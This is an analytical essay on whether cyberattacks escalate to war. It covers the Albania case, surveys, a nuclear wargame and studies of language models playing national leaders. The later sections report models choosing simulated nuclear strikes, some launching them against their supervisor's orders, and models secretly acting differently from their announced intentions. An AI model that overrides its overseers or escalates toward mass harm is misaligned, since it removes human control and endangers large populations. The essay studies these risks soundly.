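On 15 July 2022 hackers attacked the Albanian government's computers, encrypting files and wiping disks. American investigators later found that the hackers had been inside the network for about 14 months. A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility. It objected to Albania sheltering about 3,000 members of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iranian Backed Attacks on Albania Highlights Need for Cyber Capacity*.

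With help from Microsoft and the FBI, Albania concluded that four groups backed by the Iranian government were responsible for the cyberattack. On 7 September its prime minister, Edi Rama, cut diplomatic relations with Iran, calling the response "fully proportionate" (DW, *Albania cuts ties with Iran amid cyberattack allegations*, 2022). Embassy staff had 24 hours to leave. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), no country had broken off relations over a cyberattack before. Iran denied involvement, and its foreign ministry called the decision "unfounded" (Zaimi, *Iran's Balkan front*, 2022).

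In September Rama described the damage as minimal compared with the attackers' goals, with every system working again and nothing irreversibly wiped (Daily Times' *Albania cuts ties with Iran over 'cyberattack'* (2022)). A month later he said the attacks had been so debilitating that the government had considered invoking Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence, according to Cyware's *Albania weighed invoking NATO's Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack* (2022). In September he was denying Iran a success, while in October he was stressing how serious the attack had been. If the September account was accurate, Albania would have had trouble persuading its allies that this was an armed attack.

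In September hackers got into more Albanian databases, including the police system for border crossings. CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)* describes this as apparent retaliation for the break in relations. Each side responded to the other, but neither used force.

Albania had few other options, because it is a small country far from Iran. A strong state attacked by a neighbour might behave differently. The case is more useful as evidence of how time affects a government's response. Albania took 54 days to respond, which was long enough for investigators to check who was responsible and for engineers to restore services. A government whose hospitals still had no power, or whose missiles might not launch, would be under much more pressure to act before it was sure who had attacked it.

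### The record of attacks between states

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled one of the first datasets of cyber conflict between states. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rival states they studied launched cyberattacks on each other between 2001 and 2011, and most of the attacks were mild. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen later examined 272 cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016. They found that states used them mainly to spy, harass and send signals, and that victims rarely responded with anything much more severe.

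None of the 272 operations appears to have started a war. This is good evidence that governments do not treat every intrusion as an act of war, but the sample includes only operations that became public, and the attacking states chose their targets. If they avoided the targets most likely to provoke a war, such as nuclear command, that caution partly explains why no war followed.

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that secrecy partly explains the restraint. If an attacker can plausibly deny an operation, the victim can decline to respond without looking weak, and both have time to calm down. Hackers reading an enemy's messages also have a reason not to break the network, because they would lose the intelligence.

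A cyberattack can replace a more violent response. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump approved air strikes but then called them off. Instead, American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian computers used to control missiles. The Lonergans make an exception for cyber threats to nuclear command, where a misunderstanding could have much worse consequences.

The best counterexample is from Gaza, where Israel said in May 2019 that it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas, and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. In 2015 an American drone killed a hacker working for Islamic State in Syria. So governments will sometimes kill hackers, perhaps because of the hacking. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, and the United States was already at war with Islamic State. Neither Hamas nor Islamic State could retaliate as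 a major power could.

The conflicts of 2025 and 2026 fit the same pattern. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Hackers on both sides attacked websites, but the killings and the air strikes drove the crisis. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, days before a hacking group widely linked to Israel said it had destroyed data at an Iranian bank. In the 2026 American raid on Venezuela, hackers supported an operation the president had already ordered.

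A harder test came in Poland on 29 December 2025, when hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Polish officials blamed Russia. Poland, a NATO member, did not respond with force, but the heat had stayed on, so the case doesn't show what Poland would have done if people had frozen to death.

### What citizens would support

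Researchers have run several survey experiments on what people would want after a deadly attack. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described imaginary attacks on the United States to Americans, varying whether the attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons but keeping the consequences the same. When a cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, only 42 percent backed a forceful response, according to a summary on the political science site Good Authority. Support for force was much higher when a physical attack did the same harm.

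The reason is unclear. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects, and suggests that part of the reason is that cyberattacks are covert. People may hesitate to bomb a country when they doubt that it was responsible.

In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed fictional television reports of cyber and conventional terror attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained that support better than fear did.

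Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, varied several features of an attack at once to find out which ones changed Americans' views on how to respond. People generally supported answering hacking with hacking. They wanted harsher responses as the death toll rose, although billions of dollars in damage had about the same effect as a few deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022).

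Leaders deciding whether to go to war have to consider what voters will accept. These results suggest that a leader who wanted to hold back would have plenty of support after an attack like the one on Costa Rica, but would face a divided country after an attack that killed thousands. Forty-two percent is a large minority, perhaps enough support for a leader who wanted a war.

### A cyberweapon against the enemy's nuclear missiles

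In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer had 580 people play a crisis game in 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed state. The players included students, naval officers, diplomats, nuclear engineers and technology workers, and 71 percent were American. In the opening scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region and declared the region under its rule. In a more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

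The researchers varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that would probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and whether the team learned that the enemy had such a weapon against it. Each team faced one of these conditions, both or neither.

| Team's position | Nuclear alert, opening scenario | Used its cyberweapon, invasion | Used nuclear weapons, invasion |
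|---|---|---|---|
| Has the cyberweapon, not exposed to one | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Has the cyberweapon and is exposed to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exposed, with no cyberweapon | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

None of the exposed teams without a cyberweapon used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most likely to if fear of losing one's weapons led to early use. In the opening scenario, about 60 percent of these players said their weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and some explained that they doubted their own missiles would launch.

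Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyberweapon. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent is roughly six teams and 11 percent roughly three. Those numbers are too small to show a difference between the two groups that had the cyberweapon. But if having it made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would come from those two groups is about one in 700.

The cyberweapon seems to have made players overconfident. The descriptions of the team's own weapon and the enemy's contained the same warnings about uncertainty, yet players tended to trust their own weapon and to think they could fix their vulnerability to the enemy's. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyberweapon alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four planned only other attacks. A little over 30 percent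 of teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway.

Some exposed teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or handed the decision to a machine, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to fire if the enemy either used nuclear weapons or successfully attacked the command network. Under that order, a successful cyberattack on the network would lead straight to nuclear war, and so might an ordinary fault that looked like one, such as the loss of contact in Wyoming in 2010.

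The game has important limits. Each team made one plan per scenario, with no live opponent to respond to it. The researchers deliberately made the cyberweapon far more effective than a real one would probably be, except against a highly centralised system with few backups. Deciding in groups may also have reduced nuclear use. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons, but nobody has the authority to overrule an American president's order to use them.

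### Why the surveys and the wargame point in different directions

Much of the reason the surveys seem to show cyberattacks leading to restraint, and the wargame seems to show them leading to nuclear use, is that the researchers asked different questions. Survey respondents imagined being the victim of a finished attack and judged how to respond. The wargame's players were already in a crisis and had to decide whether to attack first. When players were only potential victims, they were also cautious.

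The methods also differ. Most survey respondents answer alone and finish in minutes, while the wargame's players spent about three hours on it and had to persuade one another. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of the game with a survey using the same scenario, 97.5 percent of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 percent of the survey respondents. Some survey answers may therefore come from people who misunderstood the scenario.

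The experiments suggest that a state is more dangerous when it believes it can disarm its enemy than when it finds its own networks under attack. Better AI hacking tools would make that belief more common, and the belief could cause a war even if it was wrong.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also run crisis games in which AI models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models from 2023. In each run, copies of one model governed eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to a nuclear strike. Each model had ten runs in each of three scenarios, one of which opened with a cyberattack.

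Nuclear strikes made up 0.17 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the cyberattack scenario. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so this was an average of one nuclear strike per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. About 7 percent of the actions by GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, were nuclear strikes.

Starting the scenario with a cyberattack made no clear difference. GPT-3.5's rate of nuclear strikes was slightly higher in the neutral scenario, at 0.21 percent, than in the cyberattack scenario, but the margins of error overlap. The researchers suggested that the models may have escalated because they learned from writing on international relations, which deals more with how nations escalate than with how they calm a conflict, but they left this for later experiments to test.

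Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported the results that attracted the most attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one threatened an all-out nuclear strike in 76 percent. No model made a concession, even when losing.

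All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini deliberately chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe step short of all-out war, and the game then randomly escalated that step to simulate an accident or a misunderstood order. The opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Leaders in a real crisis often believe that time is short, so a test without a deadline may make a model look safer than it is.

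The rules also rewarded escalation. The player who escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. According to some instructions, an opportunity might not come again. A model could win the game by using nuclear weapons to take a border region, but a real leader who did so could lose several cities in return. None of the seven scenarios was built around a cyberattack.

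### Why the rates of nuclear use vary so much

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models single questions instead of having them play whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The models chose from a fixed list of responses and answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In their answers about escalation, they chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time and threatened to use them 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

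| Study | Set-up | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 150 simulations, each with eight nations | 0 to 0.21% of actions, or about 7% for the model without safety training |
| Payne | 21 games between two leaders | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | About 380,000 separate answers | Under 2% of answers on escalation |

Part of the gap arises because each game involves many decisions. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns and two players, so about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and how each side reacted to the other. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

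Comparing Payne's 95 percent with the 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the invasion scenario would be even more misleading, because those teams made only one plan. In a fair comparison, people and models would play the same game. Max Lamparth and colleagues had both play through a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than human national security experts.

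### What a model's play shows about its advice

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between models are evidence about models, not about the people who run wars. They think models escalate partly because of their training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models aren't trained on them.

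This is a strong objection to using such games to predict what a president would do, but a weaker one to using them to judge a model as an adviser. If models have absorbed the exaggerated version of nuclear strategy, their advice may reflect it, and a president's staff might not notice.

A more immediate problem is that the models' advice is inconsistent. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, a model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, the model's answer was a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

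On average, the models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of cases) than when advising the United States (10 percent). The gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, so it is not necessarily a bias. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

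Designers can use this sensitivity to make models less likely to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. But changing a few sentences could also make a model more aggressive, so a military would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with its own instructions and data.

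The most important factor is how far a human leader would follow the advice, and none of these studies measures that. A president might ignore a model's proposal to make a nuclear threat but be more easily misled by a calmly worded but wrong answer blaming China for a power cut.

### Former officials on accidents

In *The Big One* (February 2026), Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack might look like. They tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. General Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA and US Cyber Command, described how a state with secret access to an enemy's water or food systems could lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. He thought fear of retaliation discouraged a planned attack on the United States, because the country would not necessarily respond "only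 in cyberspace".

That deterrent could make an accident more dangerous. If the United States has promised to respond with force to an attack on its water supply, it will find it hard to do nothing when an intrusion accidentally causes an outage, and it may not believe that the outage was a mistake. The intrusions that AI models carried out in 2026 make such an accident much easier to imagine, although no army was using those models.

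Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI that carries out attacks, detects them and reports to the people in charge. If the AI's report seems certain, a person could become confident enough to "push the Big Red Button". This resembles the overconfidence in the wargame, but here the person would be overconfident about who attacked rather than about what a weapon can do.

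Others in the group expected a deliberate attack. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, was sure an attack of unprecedented scale would come, and named Russia as a possible culprit. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, expected the attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because an attacker would not waste its best tools on everything at once.

Seven interviews are useful for ideas but not for estimating probabilities. "At least as likely" is also only a comparison, so both risks could be very small. The group's experience is mostly in American intelligence and defence, and Russian or Chinese officials might worry about different accidents.

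### Would restraint survive AI-run attacks?

An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, compares a stable international situation to a car whose new tyres and good safety features make a bad driver's mistakes less dangerous. AI could weaken several of the things that have kept cyberattacks from causing wars.

Most past cyberattacks did limited harm. If AI agents become able to keep hospitals or heating systems out of service, more attacks will kill people, and the surveys suggest that support for retaliation will rise. AI has so far helped attackers break in more than it has helped them cause such lasting damage, so the limited harm from attacks may protect against war for longer than the other protections do.

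The value of hidden access to an enemy's network has also encouraged restraint. A spy who spent a year getting in will be reluctant to lose that access by causing a blackout. If an AI agent can find another way in for a few dollars, the spy loses much less by attacking. Access to well-guarded military networks will probably stay expensive, so spies will still want to protect it.

More attacks would also create more chances for a mistake. The 272 operations between rivals average 16 a year, and the fact that none led to war is consistent with a risk of one war per thousand operations. That risk would mean a war about every 60 years at 16 operations a year, or about every six years at 160. The real risk may be far lower, and many of the extra attacks would be petty ones that officials learned to ignore, but the record is too short to show that a tenfold increase would be safe.

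Many small attacks could also be treated together as one large attack. NATO said in 2021 that the combined effect of significant malicious cyber activity might, in some circumstances, amount to an armed attack. That warning may deter a steady campaign of AI-run intrusions, but it also leaves both sides unsure which intrusion would cross that threshold.

Faster attacks usually don't force governments to decide faster. An AI agent may wipe a ministry's computers in minutes, but the government can still take 54 days to respond, as Albania did. Speed matters most when a state could lose its weapons by waiting, or when it has already let a machine respond. Governments can therefore keep much of the safety that comes from having time to decide if they refuse to automate retaliation and build command systems that would survive the first attack. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading nuclear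 communications across more nodes and pathways, partly because this would make an enemy less confident that a cyberattack could disarm its target.

AI could make it harder to identify an attacker. Many states and criminals can use the same models and agents, so their methods will look alike, and an attacker could have agents imitate another country's hackers on a large scale. Uncertainty about the culprit has often helped to keep the peace, because leaders hesitate to bomb a state that may be innocent. In a crisis, however, they will already have an enemy in mind, as some American officials did in 1998, and may not hesitate. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting whose participants expected AI agents to create new problems of control, escalation and attribution even if the agents could act alone only for short periods.

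The most dangerous case, a cyber operation during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, has almost no precedent. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* noted that nobody had yet seen one. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 has since provided an example, but the known attacks were mostly on websites, and neither country is known to have touched the other's nuclear command. If a worm spread beyond its targets, as NotPetya did, and reached a nuclear power's warning network during a war, that country's leaders would have to judge within minutes whether it was an accident.

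Direct communication could help governments during a cyber crisis. Since 2013 the United States and Russia have had an agreement to use their nuclear hotline for serious cyber incidents, and in 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. But a state can explain an accident only if it knows that it caused one, and it may not know if its AI agent has strayed into the wrong network.
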